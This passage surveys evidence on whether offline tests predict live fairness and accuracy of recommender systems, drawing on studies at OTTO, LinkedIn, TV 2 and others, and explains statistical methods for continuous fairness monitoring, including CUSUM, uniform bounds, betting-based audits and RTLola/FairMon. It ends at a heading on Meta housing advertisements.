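An accuracy score can miss large differences in live results. Two of the variants recommended tours with similar attributes, and both had an nDCG of 0.21 over the first 100 positions. Among users who had viewed up to five tours, however, one had a click rate of 1.12% and the other 0.56%. Peska and Vojtas think the second did badly because it rarely repeated tours that users had already viewed.

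The live ranking was imprecise. The 12 variants received 928 clicks in total, or about 77 each, so chance could shift a variant's click rate by about 22% either way. This noise limits how accurate any offline score can appear. If two identical live tests correlated at only 0.5, even an offline score that matched the true click rates perfectly would correlate at about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5) with either test.

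Peska and Vojtas also trained a model to predict live results from offline scores and used it to choose new candidates from the 800 variants. In a second live test, the candidates chosen for clicks had a click rate of 0.69%, compared with 0.64% for the best variant from the first test, but the difference was not significant.

Simulation allows a more controlled comparison. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean et al., 2020) tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. Each recommender started with randomly sampled ratings, so the missing ratings were random, unlike those in a real log. It then made recommendations to simulated users and retrained on their ratings. In all six environments, recommenders with a higher offline nDCG tended to earn higher average ratings. Among the best recommenders, though, a higher nDCG brought little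 improvement in ratings.

Prediction failed for several recommenders in an environment where users' tastes could change:

- A recommender that showed everyone the highest-rated items had almost the same nDCG as random choice but earned much higher ratings. Repeated exposure had made users like its topics more. When the researchers fixed users' tastes, it did no better than random choice.
- AutoRec, a neural model, started out barely better than random choice. Once it had learned from ratings of its own recommendations, it quickly matched the best recommenders.
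- LLORMA, which combines several matrix factorisation models, had a relatively low offline score because the offline test trained it on only 80,000 of the 100,000 available ratings. With all of them, its nDCG rose to 0.948, and it did well from the start of the simulation.

Krauth and colleagues also checked whether recommending a wider range of items went with higher ratings. It did in one environment but not in another, and the Gini coefficient gave the same results. A platform therefore can't assume that spreading exposure will affect its ratings the way it affected another service's.

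Agreement about size is the hardest to test. Wilm and Normann (2025) tested it at OTTO, a German online shop, in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*. They trained one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, they gave each of five random groups of users a different setting, and the test covered about 26.5 million impressions in total. One of their offline measures, order density, is the share of clicked items in the model's top 20 that users later ordered.

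| Offline measure | Live result | Live change for a 1% offline increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Click rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

A value of 1% would mean that the live change matched the offline change. Recall's value was close to that for clicks, but recall predicted the wrong direction of change for orders per click, so a metric that predicts one live result well can be wrong about another. The interval for order density is too wide to give a precise estimate of the size of the effect.

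The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the analysis treats impressions as independent even though one user can supply many of them. All five groups used the same model, so the slopes may not apply to a comparison of different algorithms.

None of these live studies measured a fairness gap, which is harder to predict than overall performance. Suppose an offline test predicts each group's click rate with a typical error of one percentage point. This is accurate enough to choose between two recommenders whose click rates differ by five points. But if the true gap between two user groups is half a point and the errors for the two groups are unrelated, the predicted gap will have the wrong sign about 36% of the time.

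### Representative hiring lists at LinkedIn

The clearest agreement between offline and live fairness results comes from LinkedIn's hiring tool. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik et al., 2019) describes re-ranking candidates so that the gender mix in each list matches the mix among everyone who met the recruiter's search criteria. The algorithm fills the list from the top. Each gender's minimum number of places is its target share times the length of the list so far, rounded down. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm adds that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that has not reached its maximum.

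The offline test used invented candidates with random scores. Re-ranking brought the candidate lists much closer to the target mix, and the researchers proved that the algorithm always meets the minimums when there are no more than three groups. In the three-week live test, the share of searches that met the minimums rose from 33% to 95%. It fell short of 100%, possibly because some searches had too few candidates of one gender.

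The researchers also measured how far the worse-off gender fell below its target:

skew = ln(share of the top 100 places / target share)

The average skew rose from −0.259 to −0.011, which means that the worse-off gender went from roughly 77% of its target share to 99%.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm decides the gender mix of a list and recruiters can't change it. The live test confirmed that the method worked on real searches, but it did not test a prediction about people's behaviour. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted both stayed within 1% of their previous levels. The published results don't separate these messages by gender, so they don't show whether the worse-off gender heard from more recruiters.

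The offline test also showed a loss of quality that the live test did not detect. The offline test used each candidate's score as their true relevance, so moving anyone out of score order was bound to lower nDCG.

### Film recommendations at TV 2

Offline and live results are less likely to agree when the live measure depends on what users do. The Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 has tested Calibrated Popularity both offline and live. This is the re-ranking method whose effect Spotify users did not notice. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2022) reports the offline test, which used the broadcaster's logs. *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023) reports the live test on TV 2's streaming service, in which half of the users received re-ranked lists. The live rows below are from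 the first of the live test's three phases.

| Test | Measure | Standard lists | Calibrated lists | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Precision | 0.875 | 0.837 | −4% |
| Offline | Share of the catalogue recommended | 32.1% | 39.2% | +22% |
| Offline | Gini coefficient | 0.874 | 0.844 | −3% |
| Live | Click rate | 24.87% | 25.18% | +1% |
| Live | Different films exposed | 3,038 | 2,682 | −12% |
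| Live | Different films watched | 2,545 | 2,884 | +13% |

The offline test predicted that the calibrated recommendations would cover more of the catalogue, but users in the live test saw fewer distinct films. The offline test gave every user a list of fixed length, whereas the live count included every film that users reached by scrolling. Klimashevskaia and colleagues think that users with the standard lists scrolled further in search of something to watch. If so, the fall in exposed films may be a sign that the calibrated lists suited users better. The field study didn't report a live Gini coefficient, so it doesn't show whether exposure became more equal.

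The increase in films watched is also hard to interpret. Users with calibrated lists watched more distinct films than appeared in their recommendations, so they must have found some elsewhere on the service. The study gives no margin of error for these counts.

The live test used different settings from the offline one because early trials had revealed two problems. Re-ranking mostly changed the end of a ten-film list, and too few users scrolled that far. Classing the top 20% of films as popular also made most users look like fans of popular films. As a result, fewer than 30% of users in the test group received any change. The researchers shortened the re-ranked part of the list to five films and limited the popular class to the top 5%.

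In the second phase, they reduced it again, to 2.5%, and the click rate was 4.2% lower than with the standard lists. This is close to the fall in offline precision, but the settings were so different that the match may be a coincidence. In the third phase, the researchers inserted less popular films at random, regardless of relevance, and the click rate was 2.3% higher than with the standard lists. They suggest that people may be curious about films they have not seen. They used one-tailed tests, which can detect a change in only one direction, although the effects were in both directions. With two-tailed tests, only the third phase's result would be significant at the 5% level.

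### Paper recommendations at a conference

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, argue that rankings are often unfair because they treat uncertain differences in merit as certain. If two products have ten reviews each and average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8, the second may well be better, yet a standard ranking always puts it below the first. Their fairness rule applies to every item and every list length k:

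chance of a place in the top k ≥ φ × probability of being among the k best items

When φ is 1, an item with a 40% probability of being the best must come first in at least 40% of rankings. To achieve this, the algorithm draws a plausible merit for each item from its range of uncertainty and sorts the items by those merits.

The researchers tested this ranking on a system that recommended papers to people attending KDD 2020, a data-mining conference. The system showed five papers per page, and a paper counted as exposed if the user scrolled to its page. The Gini coefficient of exposure was 0.330 for the standard ranking (213 active users) and 0.300 for the fair ranking (248 active users). The fair ranking also roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure.

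Engagement did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the sample was too small to show that the fair ranking did no harm. People with the fair ranking read 28% fewer abstracts on average and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, though they bookmarked almost twice as many. The share of users who read at least one abstract was 43% with the standard ranking and 41% with the fair one, with a 95% interval for the difference from a fall of 11.5 percentage points to a rise of 6.6. With groups this small, the fall would have to be about 13 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a five-point fall would take about 1,500 users in each group.

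The same paper includes an offline test on MovieLens, in which the fair ranking lowered nDCG by less than one percentage point. Both tests suggest that users lose little, but they are too different for the MovieLens result to count as a prediction of the conference result. In the MovieLens test, the researchers ranked films by their average rating among all users, while the conference system ranked papers for each person, partly by how similar their text was to that person's own publications. The conference system also used a different model of uncertainty, and the offline test did not estimate a Gini coefficient of exposure. To make a comparable prediction, Singh and colleagues would have had to forecast the conference system's Gini coefficient and engagement before launch, using the same model of merit.

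### News recommendations and recent trials

The Austrian newspaper Die Presse introduced personalised recommendations on its website in October 2020. Lacic, Fadljevic and colleagues (2021), in *What Drives Readership?*, measured how strongly reading was concentrated on a few popular articles during the first two weeks. Reading was less concentrated on the last day than on the first among anonymous readers, but the concentration hardly changed among subscribers.

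This is weak evidence that the recommendations were responsible. The study compared days rather than randomly assigned groups, and it pooled five algorithms, one of which recommended only the most popular articles. During the two weeks, a COVID-19 lockdown was announced and a terror attack took place in Vienna, and both events drew readers to the same few articles. Depending on the device, readers saw only 18% to 27% of the recommendations generated for them. The study had no offline fairness test, so it can't show whether offline and live results agree.

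Recent work has added few matched comparisons. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system on the video platform Kwai that looks, for each new video, for users whose responses would encourage its creator. The paper reports that the system significantly improved creators' experience.

The exposure planned for creators can also differ from what they receive. Only about 30% of Kwai's users visit on a given day. If an offline plan assigned a video to 1,000 typical users, about 300 would open the app that day, and some of them would already have too many other videos waiting. The system therefore assigns videos only to users it expects to visit within a day and whose waiting videos have not reached a fixed limit.

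Live results for creators can be misleading too. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) analyses A/B tests that confine a share of creators and viewers to a separate pool, where viewers have less content to choose from and engagement falls. The average creator loses the same fraction of engagement as the average viewer, because both averages are calculated from the same total engagement. How the loss is spread among creators depends on how the recommender allocates viewers, so correcting the average would not be enough to correct a measure of provider-side fairness.

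Much new fairness research still relies on offline tests or simulation. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) compares eight provider-fairness methods on held-out data, and Jaoua and colleagues tested their 2025 method only in simulation. Two studies of large platforms also lack a matched comparison of offline and live results. Beutel and colleagues at Google ran live experiments but measured fairness on held-out pairs, and the TikTok study only simulated its interventions.

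| Intervention | Offline result | Live result | Type of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative ranking, LinkedIn | Gender mix closer to target; lower nDCG | Representative searches up from 33% to 95%; no significant change in messages | Same direction for representation; predicted loss of quality not detected |
| Calibrated Popularity, TV 2 | Coverage up 22%; precision down 4% | Films exposed down 12%; click rate up 1% (not significant) | Opposite direction for coverage; unclear for quality |
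| Ranking under uncertainty, KDD 2020 | nDCG down by less than one point, on films | Gini coefficient down from 0.330 to 0.300; effect on engagement unclear | No matched prediction |
| Personalised news, Die Presse | None | Reading less concentrated among anonymous users | No comparison possible |

### Conditions that appear to favour agreement

In the accuracy studies, agreement was strongest when the offline label and the live measure recorded the same kind of event. At Amazon, offline results based on purchases predicted live purchases, and at OTTO, those based on clicks predicted live clicks. Both companies also used recent data, which left less time for users, items or the current recommender to change.

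Larger live differences were easier to predict offline. Judging by the percentages in the Amazon study, nDCG with purchase labels agreed with the live test on 98 of the 101 pairs with a significant live difference, but on only 9 of the other 13. Fairness gaps are often small, so their direction in a live test may be just as hard to predict.

For provider-side fairness, offline and live results seem more likely to agree when the platform controls the outcome directly. LinkedIn's algorithm set the gender mix of each list, whereas the number of films exposed at TV 2 depended on how far people scrolled. A platform can make its offline and live measures more comparable by calculating both over the positions that users see without scrolling, but this would not help it predict which of the visible items people will choose.

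Very few cases support these conclusions about fairness. Only the LinkedIn and TV 2 interventions have both an offline and a live result for a similar fairness measure, and only TV 2's offline test used logged data. The offline and live results agreed in direction in one case and disagreed in the other. By Wang and colleagues' method, the 95% interval for the true rate of agreement would run from 9% to 91%. If the results agreed in 36 of 40 such cases, the interval would narrow to between 77% and 96%.

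Neither case can show whether offline tests rank fairness methods correctly, because each platform tested only one method and its variants live. The offline and live measures also differ too much to compare effect sizes. Both cases concern fairness to providers, and none of these studies reports matching offline and live results for fairness to users.

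## How continuous fairness monitoring works

Offline tests do not reliably predict live fairness, and an A/B test usually ends after a few weeks, so a platform has to keep measuring to know how fair a recommender is in the months after launch. A fairness monitor automatically re-estimates a fairness measure as new live data arrive and signals when the measure crosses a limit.

Suppose the invented music service sets up a monitor after the complaints from its older listeners. Every night, the monitor compares the share of recommended songs that listeners under 30 play to the end with the share for listeners over 60. If the gap is more than five percentage points, it sends an alert. The true shares are 50% for the younger listeners and 40% for the older ones, so the monitor should send an alert. An error at any step, from logging the plays to comparing the gap with the limit, could prevent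 this.

### Recording events and attaching group labels

The monitor needs a complete record of what the service recommended and what listeners did. If an app update stops recording finished songs on old phones, and older listeners play a quarter of their finished songs on those phones, their measured completion rate falls from 40% to 30% even though their recommendations haven't changed. Counting the events from each type of device every day would reveal the fault.

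Some outcomes also arrive late. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor on records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend within two years. The monitor had to wait two years before it could count a prediction of reoffending as false. A music platform can tell within minutes whether a listener finished a song, but a platform that measures subscription renewals may have replaced its model several times before the results come in.

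Next, each event needs a group label, here the listener's age band. Many people never state their age, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of the older listeners have stated their age and finish 46% of recommended songs, while the other half have not and finish 34%. The monitor compares 46% with the younger listeners' 50%, measures a gap of four points and sends no alert.

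A platform can instead infer age from behaviour, but mistakes in the labels mix the groups and usually shrink the gap between them. If the mistakes are unrelated to how many songs people finish, then

measured gap = true gap × (share of "older" labels that are correct + share of "younger" labels that are correct − 1)

The table shows what happens to the true gap of ten points if the inference is wrong for 20% of people in each group.

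| | Half of listeners are older | One in ten listeners is older |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "older" labels | 80% | 31% |
| Correct "younger" labels | 80% | 97% |
| Finish rate of those labelled older | 42.0% | 46.9% |
| Finish rate of those labelled younger | 48.0% | 49.7% |
| Measured gap | 6.0 points | 2.8 points |

Mislabelling distorts the smaller group more because the younger people wrongly placed in it outnumber its correctly labelled members. Out of 1,000 listeners, 100 are older, and the inference labels 80 of them correctly. It also labels 180 of the 900 younger listeners as older, so only 80 of the 260 "older" labels are correct. The measured gap is then well under the limit.

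If the platform knows the true ages of a representative sample, it can estimate these error rates and correct the measured gap, here by dividing it by 0.28. This also makes the margin of error about 3.6 times as wide. The correction needs regular updates because the accuracy of the age inference can change. With groups of equal size, improving that accuracy from 80% to 90% would raise the measured gap from six points to eight, even if the service treated everyone the same way as before.

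Labelling errors related to behaviour can make the measured gap too large or too small. If the platform infers age from the songs people play, it may label older fans of current hits as younger. If it serves these fans well, the people it still labels as older will be worse served than older listeners in general, which exaggerates the gap.

### Choosing a time window and a limit

A monitor that averages over its whole history reacts slowly. If the groups were equal for 300 days and a new model then caused a ten-point gap, the average gap would still be under one point a month later and would take 300 days to reach five points. The average over a seven-day window would pass five points on the fourth day. But shorter windows hold less data, so their estimates are less precise. With 2,000 independent plays from each group, the margin of error for the gap is about three points either way.

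Early estimates vary even more. Baumeister and colleagues steady them by starting from a prior, which works like a number of imaginary observations:

estimate = (successes + prior × k) / (observations + k)

Suppose a company has rejected its first three female applicants and accepted two of its first three male applicants. The raw acceptance rates are 0% and 67%. With a prior of 50% and k = 24, the estimates are 44% and 52%, a gap too small to cause alarm after six decisions. But the prior still makes up half of the estimate for a group with only 24 real observations in the window, so it can hide a real gap when a group is small.

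The monitor then compares the estimate with the limit. Judging each window separately can miss a small, persistent breach. Suppose the limit is ten points, the gap stays at 13, and the margin of error is four. Every interval runs from nine to 17 points, so a monitor that requires the whole interval to be above the limit never sends an alert. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excesses instead. In its usual form,

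score = the larger of 0 and (previous score + gap − limit − slack)

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, sets a limit of ten points with one point of slack, and triggers an alert when the score passes ten. A constant gap of 13 points adds two to the score in each window and triggers an alert in the sixth. Chance errors also accumulate, so the slack has to suit the amount of noise. Narla tested the monitor on classifiers for tasks such as lending, and only with simulated drift. In the simulation, the gap moved 60% of the way back to its size before a fairness correction. The test shows that the calculation works, but not how often the monitor would raise false alarms on live data.

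A threshold can also adapt over time. FACTER, a fairness method for recommenders, sets a threshold offline and then updates it during monitoring. Its score combines prediction error with the difference between the recommendations that similar users receive. *Reproducing FACTER* (2026) found that the original paper and its code differ in how they update the threshold. The update rule matters because a slow decline could go undetected if the threshold rises with recent scores.

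### Alerts, diagnosis and repair

*MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor that has checked product recommendations every four hours for more than six months. It looks for nonsensical recommendations rather than unfair ones, but a fairness monitor could handle alerts in the same way. Each alert names the check that failed and gives the current value, the change and the length of the baseline period. To prevent false alarms after a change to the monitor, the system sends no drift alerts until the baseline is at least three days old. If a drift check crashes, the system logs the error and continues, so engineers who don't read the log could wrongly assume the recommender is healthy.

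To find the cause of an alert, engineers break down the results. In one incident, MOSS traced a fault to a particular placement, product category and part of the algorithm. The music service could compare the gap across devices, countries and model versions. But some comparisons may show a gap by chance, and the cause may be something the log does not record.

Trying to correct a fairness gap can widen it. Narla applied one common correction, which gives each group its own decision threshold, to 18 combinations of model and dataset. It reduced the gap in nine of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 points, but widened it in three of the four where the gap had been below five. A platform that automatically applies a correction after a false alarm may therefore create unfairness.

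Rolling back to the previous version is often safer. The system in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), which checks the quality of written explanations, keeps its old scoring rules so that it can roll back, and requires a person to approve new ones. However, rolling back a recommender does not remove the data logged since the old version was replaced. If older listeners have spent three months hearing a narrow range of songs, their recent histories will lead the old model towards the same songs. A seven-day window also takes a week to fill with data from the restored model, so the alert may continue after the problem has ended.

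### The cost of checking every night

If both age groups finished exactly the same share of songs, a test at the 5% significance level would still report a difference on one night in 20, on average. Over two weeks, the length of TikTok's series of daily estimates, the chance of at least one false alarm in independent tests is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

After 90 nights it is 99%. Overlapping windows make the tests less independent and slow this growth, but they don't stop it.

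A platform that plans exactly 14 nightly tests can divide the 5% equally among them and use a level of 0.36% each night. A monitor with no end date needs a different rule, such as using 2.5% on the first night and halving the level each night after that, so that the total never exceeds 5%. By the 14th night, however, the level would be 0.0003%, and the monitor would miss all but very large gaps.

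*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees a monitor can give. A pointwise bound means that, on any one date chosen in advance, the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true gap. A uniform bound means there is a 95% chance that every interval the monitor ever produces contains it. Pointwise bounds suit an analyst who checks once, but an alert that can go off on any night needs uniform bounds, because some pointwise interval will eventually be wrong if monitoring continues indefinitely. The paper proves this for a simple series of coin tosses.

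For systems whose state the monitor can fully observe, the two margins of error are:

pointwise error = √[ w² × ln(2/δ) / (2t) ]

uniform error = √[ 1.064 × w² × (2 ln(π ln(w²t) / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t ]

Here t is the number of observations, δ is the permitted chance of error, and w is the width of an observation's possible range. If each observation compares one play from each group, the difference lies between −1 and 1, so w = 2. Reducing the error to five percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 3,000 pairs with the pointwise formula and 15,000 with the uniform one.

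Recommender data do not meet the assumptions behind these formulas. They assume a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of each event depends only on the current state, and they require those probabilities to stay fixed. Retraining, new songs and new tastes all change them. A platform could restart the monitor after each retraining, but if it retrains every night, each run has only one day of data. The platform also can't observe everything that affects a listener's response.

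Henzinger and colleagues have a version of the monitor for partly hidden systems, but it requires a known limit on how long the starting state noticeably affects the system. In their test on a simulated bank, the limit they calculated was so cautious that the monitor would have needed about a trillion observations to estimate the gap in loan approval rates to within 0.1. A platform making 100 million recommendations a day would take about 27 years to collect that many.

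*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that allows for change. Its monitor tracks the average credit scores of two groups while a bank's loans alter them. It subtracts the changes so far from each observation, averages the results to estimate the starting average, then adds the total change back to get the current one. Judged by credit scores in simulated lending, a bank that equalised loan chances for eligible applicants became less fair over time than one that maximised its own reward.

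The method gives only pointwise bounds, and it requires a rule for how much each event changes the group's average. Such a rule is simple for credit scores. If a repaid loan adds one point to one person's score, the average of a group of 1,000 rises by 0.001. There is no comparable rule for how much one recommended song changes older listeners' average satisfaction. The method also assumes that the monitor has data on which group each person belongs to.

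### Betting that the system is unfair

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a uniform guarantee with assumptions that a recommender can come closer to meeting. They imagine a sceptic who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the difference between the groups. In each round, the monitor takes one outcome from each group and updates the wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (outcome in group A − outcome in group B)]

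The sceptic chooses λ, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing the outcomes. If the system is fair, no betting strategy makes the wealth grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The monitor can therefore check the wealth after every round and send an alert when it reaches 20.

In the music service, let an outcome be 1 if the listener finishes the song and 0 otherwise. With finish rates of 50% and 40%, the younger listener alone finishes in 30% of random pairs and the older listener alone in 20%. With λ = 0.2, these results multiply the wealth by 1.2 and 0.8 respectively, and all other pairs leave it unchanged. After 300 typical pairs, the wealth is

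1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ = 20.5

A gap half as large would take about four times as many pairs, or 1,200. Both figures assume the best possible λ from the start. The method starts with λ = 0 and updates it using data from earlier rounds, so it takes longer.

Any two groups differ slightly, and with enough data this test would detect even a trivial difference. Chugg and colleagues therefore describe a version with a tolerance. It subtracts the tolerance from the difference in each round, places a separate bet in each direction and sends an alert when the wealth from either bet reaches 40. With a tolerance of five points, the music service would need about 1,450 pairs to detect its ten-point gap, again with the best λ.

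The researchers compared the basic betting test with repeated conventional tests on data about credit defaults, incomes and health insurance. Without correction, the conventional tests were occasionally faster, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. Halving the significance level with each repetition made them slower than the betting test. In another experiment, an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 rounds, and the betting test detected the change while still limiting false alarms.

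The method allows the model and the population to change, as long as a fair system has no gap at any point. It also works with people sampled at unequal but known probabilities, although this delays detection. A recommender's raw log does not meet the sampling requirement, because one heavy listener may supply hundreds of plays and someone who has just skipped a song may be more likely to skip the next. Drawing a new random listener from each group for every bet, and using only one of their plays, would remove most of this problem. Group labels still have to be correct, and the test may miss a gap that opens and closes quickly. The test ends once it sends an alert, so the platform has to restart it after a repair, with a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

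An audit can check results one at a time without using live data. The audit in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), for example, draws its cases from a fixed held-out pool, so it can't detect changes in the users.

### Stream-based monitoring with RTLola and FairMon

RTLola is a language for writing monitors that process events as they arrive. Engineers have used it for drones and computer networks. A specification names the incoming streams of data, defines new streams calculated from them, and sets triggers that raise an alert. The music service's monitor could consist of little more than one line:

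`trigger abs(finished.prob(given: older, over: 7d) - finished.prob(given: younger, over: 7d)) > 0.05`

The term `finished.prob(given: older, over: 7d)` is the share of recommended songs that older listeners finished in the last seven days. The probability operator is new in FairMon, a tool that also plots the results as they change. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) uses operators like this one to shorten a specification for COMPAS from 30 lines to 13, which makes it easier to check for mistakes.

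The 2025 study by much the same team tested RTLola on three tasks:

- In simulated hiring, a fair system accepted half of all applicants, while an unfair one accepted 50% of men and 20% of women. With a limit of ten points, the monitor raised no alarms about the fair system and constant alarms about the unfair one after about 85 time steps.
- In simulated university admissions, the results depended heavily on the settings. With k = 80 in the prior, random selection caused 187 times as many alarms as an algorithm designed to equalise acceptance rates. With k = 30, it caused only about six times as many.
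- On the COMPAS records, the monitor detected unequal false positive rates within a month of the first two-year outcomes. The researchers replayed data from 2013 and 2014, so this was a simulation of live monitoring.

FairMon's main new test used the European Union's public database of content moderation decisions. The researchers compared how often the Google Play Store moderated content automatically in different languages in December 2025. The daily share of automatic moderation was always above 90% for Italian and English. For German, it often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. A monitor with a one-day window would report a gap that disappears every weekend, while a seven-day window would hide this pattern. Automatic moderation is not necessarily worse, so the data can't show which language group received better decisions.

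Neither study monitored a recommender. The method assumes that cases do not affect each other, but a recommender learns from one listener's plays and uses them to choose songs for others. The triggers also compare an estimate directly with a limit. The prior reduces false alarms at the start, but nothing corrects for checking repeatedly over months.

Scale could also be an obstacle. RTLola was faster than two databases, but the tests involved at most a few hundred or a few thousand applicants, not millions of recommendations. Retrieving the data can also take longer than the calculation. Retrieving one day of Instagram's moderation records, about 5.5 million, took almost two hours. Filtering them at the source to the 380,000 relevant records cut this to eight minutes.

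### Repairing a list before delivery with FAIRGate

The monitors so far send an alert after people have received unfair recommendations. Jain, Ayiku and Fletcher (2026), in *FAIRGate*, try to correct each list before the user sees it. A conventional recommender supplies 100 candidates. The system measures how popular they are, how exposure is divided between groups of items, and how closely the list matches the user's past tastes. A language model then chooses from a fixed menu of policies:

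- include more of the less popular items
- balance exposure between groups
- limit the share of a dominant group
- protect the match with the user's tastes
- leave the list alone

The language model also proposes changes, but ordinary code carries them out. The code scores each possible replacement as

score = α × relevance + β × gain for less popular items + γ × gain for under-exposed groups − λ × loss of match with the user's tastes

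A validator then checks that the new list meets the chosen policy without losing too much relevance. If the list fails, the system relaxes a lower-priority policy or abstains. Finally, the language model writes an explanation from the record of these checks.

Jain and colleagues tested the system offline, without live users, on 1,000 people from a MovieLens dataset, holding back each person's latest film. The fixed-order version in the table applies the same policies in a set sequence.

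| Method | Users whose held-back film was in the top ten | Coverage of less popular films | Gini coefficient between genres | Chosen policy met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 53 | 0.106 | 0.692 | – |
| Simple re-ranking | 52 | 0.116 | 0.690 | – |
| FAIRGate, fixed order | 57 | 0.117 | 0.658 | 9.1% |
| FAIRGate, language model | 56 | 0.128 | 0.667 | 60.7% |

The language model's version raised coverage of less popular films by 22% compared with BPR. The claim that relevance did not fall is much weaker, because it depends on a difference of three users in 1,000. The fixed-order version also divided exposure more evenly among genres.

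The evidence that the language model chooses well is mixed. Jain and colleagues used validation data to find the policy that would most improve exposure within the relevance budget. The language model picked that policy 29% of the time, compared with 45% for the fixed order. It chose promoting less popular films as its main policy for only one user in 1,000, so most of the gain in coverage was probably a side effect of other repairs. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old, and a newer one might choose better. The system never abstained in the main test, so the test does not show whether it would leave a list alone when it should.

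FAIRGate and a fairness monitor could complement each other. FAIRGate can correct the positions of items, but it has no information about how people will respond, and it measures relevance by the recommender's own scores. If the recommender scores songs by independent artists too low, FAIRGate will treat good replacements as irrelevant. A monitor could check whether the repaired lists lead to more plays for those artists and whether users keep finishing the songs.

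### Causes that a monitor can and cannot detect

Using live data removes some of the differences between offline scores and results after launch, because a monitor measures the lists that people receive, with the current users and catalogue. Problems that come from the log itself still affect the monitor.

| Cause of the difference | What a monitor can detect | What else the platform needs |
|---|---|---|
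| A group's items move down the list | A fall in its share of exposure | Viewing rates for each position |
| The mix of users changes | Changes in group sizes and in the gap within each segment | Correct group labels |
| A feedback loop builds up | A trend over successive models | A comparison group to establish the cause |
| A small A/B test misjudged the full launch | A change in the gap as traffic increases | Some randomly chosen users who keep the old version |
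| Dissatisfied users leave | Departures, if it follows a fixed set of users | Reasons for leaving |
| Missing labels | Nothing about preferences for items never shown | Random traffic or reliable propensities |
| Ambiguous clicks | A sudden change in one group's behaviour | Surveys of each group |

Running the monitor more often doesn't solve the problem of missing labels. If it counted unshown items as dislikes, it would produce a perfect score on Dong and colleagues' measure every night. TikTok's daily estimates avoid this only because they include random traffic.

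Ambiguous clicks are slightly different because a monitor can at least detect a sudden change in behaviour. But if older listeners' finish rate has been ten points lower for years, the monitor can't show whether the cause is poor recommendations or a habit of skipping the ends of songs.

More data will not correct these errors, because confidence intervals and uniform bounds account only for chance variation. In the example with inferred ages, where one listener in ten is older, a million independent plays would give a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 3.0 points, even though the true gap would still be ten points.

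## Monitoring by companies and regulators

Monitoring makes a recommender fairer only if someone chooses what to measure, investigates the alerts and fixes the cause. At large companies, much of this work falls to the engineers who build the recommender. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 of these practitioners at seven technology companies that each have more than a billion customers a year.

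### Fairness work inside seven large companies

The engineers dealt with fairness at three stages. While they gathered training data, the legal team told them which sensitive attributes they could not use. The engineers also wrote their first measures of unfairness at this stage, largely by intuition. Once they had a model, they applied these measures offline and searched the results by hand for anything unexpected. The company's fairness team typically joined only at live testing, when changes were harder to make.

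Offline evaluation missed many problems. Yan and colleagues argue that historical test data are enough for many prediction tasks but not for a recommender, because its results depend on how people respond to new recommendations. One engineer said it was not rare to find another bias after deployment.

The engineers therefore treated the launch as part of the test. They examined data and feedback from real users for kinds of unfairness they had not anticipated, wrote measures to detect them, changed the model and checked again. A typical project ended with more than five new measures, although it had usually started with some from earlier projects. Published measures were hard to adapt, partly because most are designed for a few groups and the engineers had thousands. Half of the participants also had trouble reusing their own company's measures, because nobody had recorded what the old code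 was for.

Custom measures can reveal problems that standard ones would miss, but they are weaker evidence. An engineer who writes a measure after looking at the data may find a gap that is due to chance. If every project has its own measures, engineers also can't easily tell whether the latest recommender is fairer than the one before. One participant acknowledged that correcting a model with its own users' new data risks confirming what the engineers already believe.

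All 11 participants spent 10% of their time or less on fairness. They worried mainly about keeping the system running, and did not regard a fairness problem as a comparable emergency. An outage affects everyone at once and is obvious within minutes, whereas a fairness gap may take weeks to distinguish from noise. Management also judged projects by results other than fairness. Most participants could decide whether to follow the fairness team's advice. One participant would normally remove a single feature on request, but anything that took a lot of work needed a broader discussion. The legal team's instructions were much easier to follow, because a "no" was final and came with reasons.

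The sample is small, and people who agree to discuss fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Yan and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and interviewed nobody from the legal, data or fairness teams. The interviews, which date from 2022, show that these problems existed at some very large companies, but not how common they were or whether they have changed since.

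### Housing advertisements at Meta

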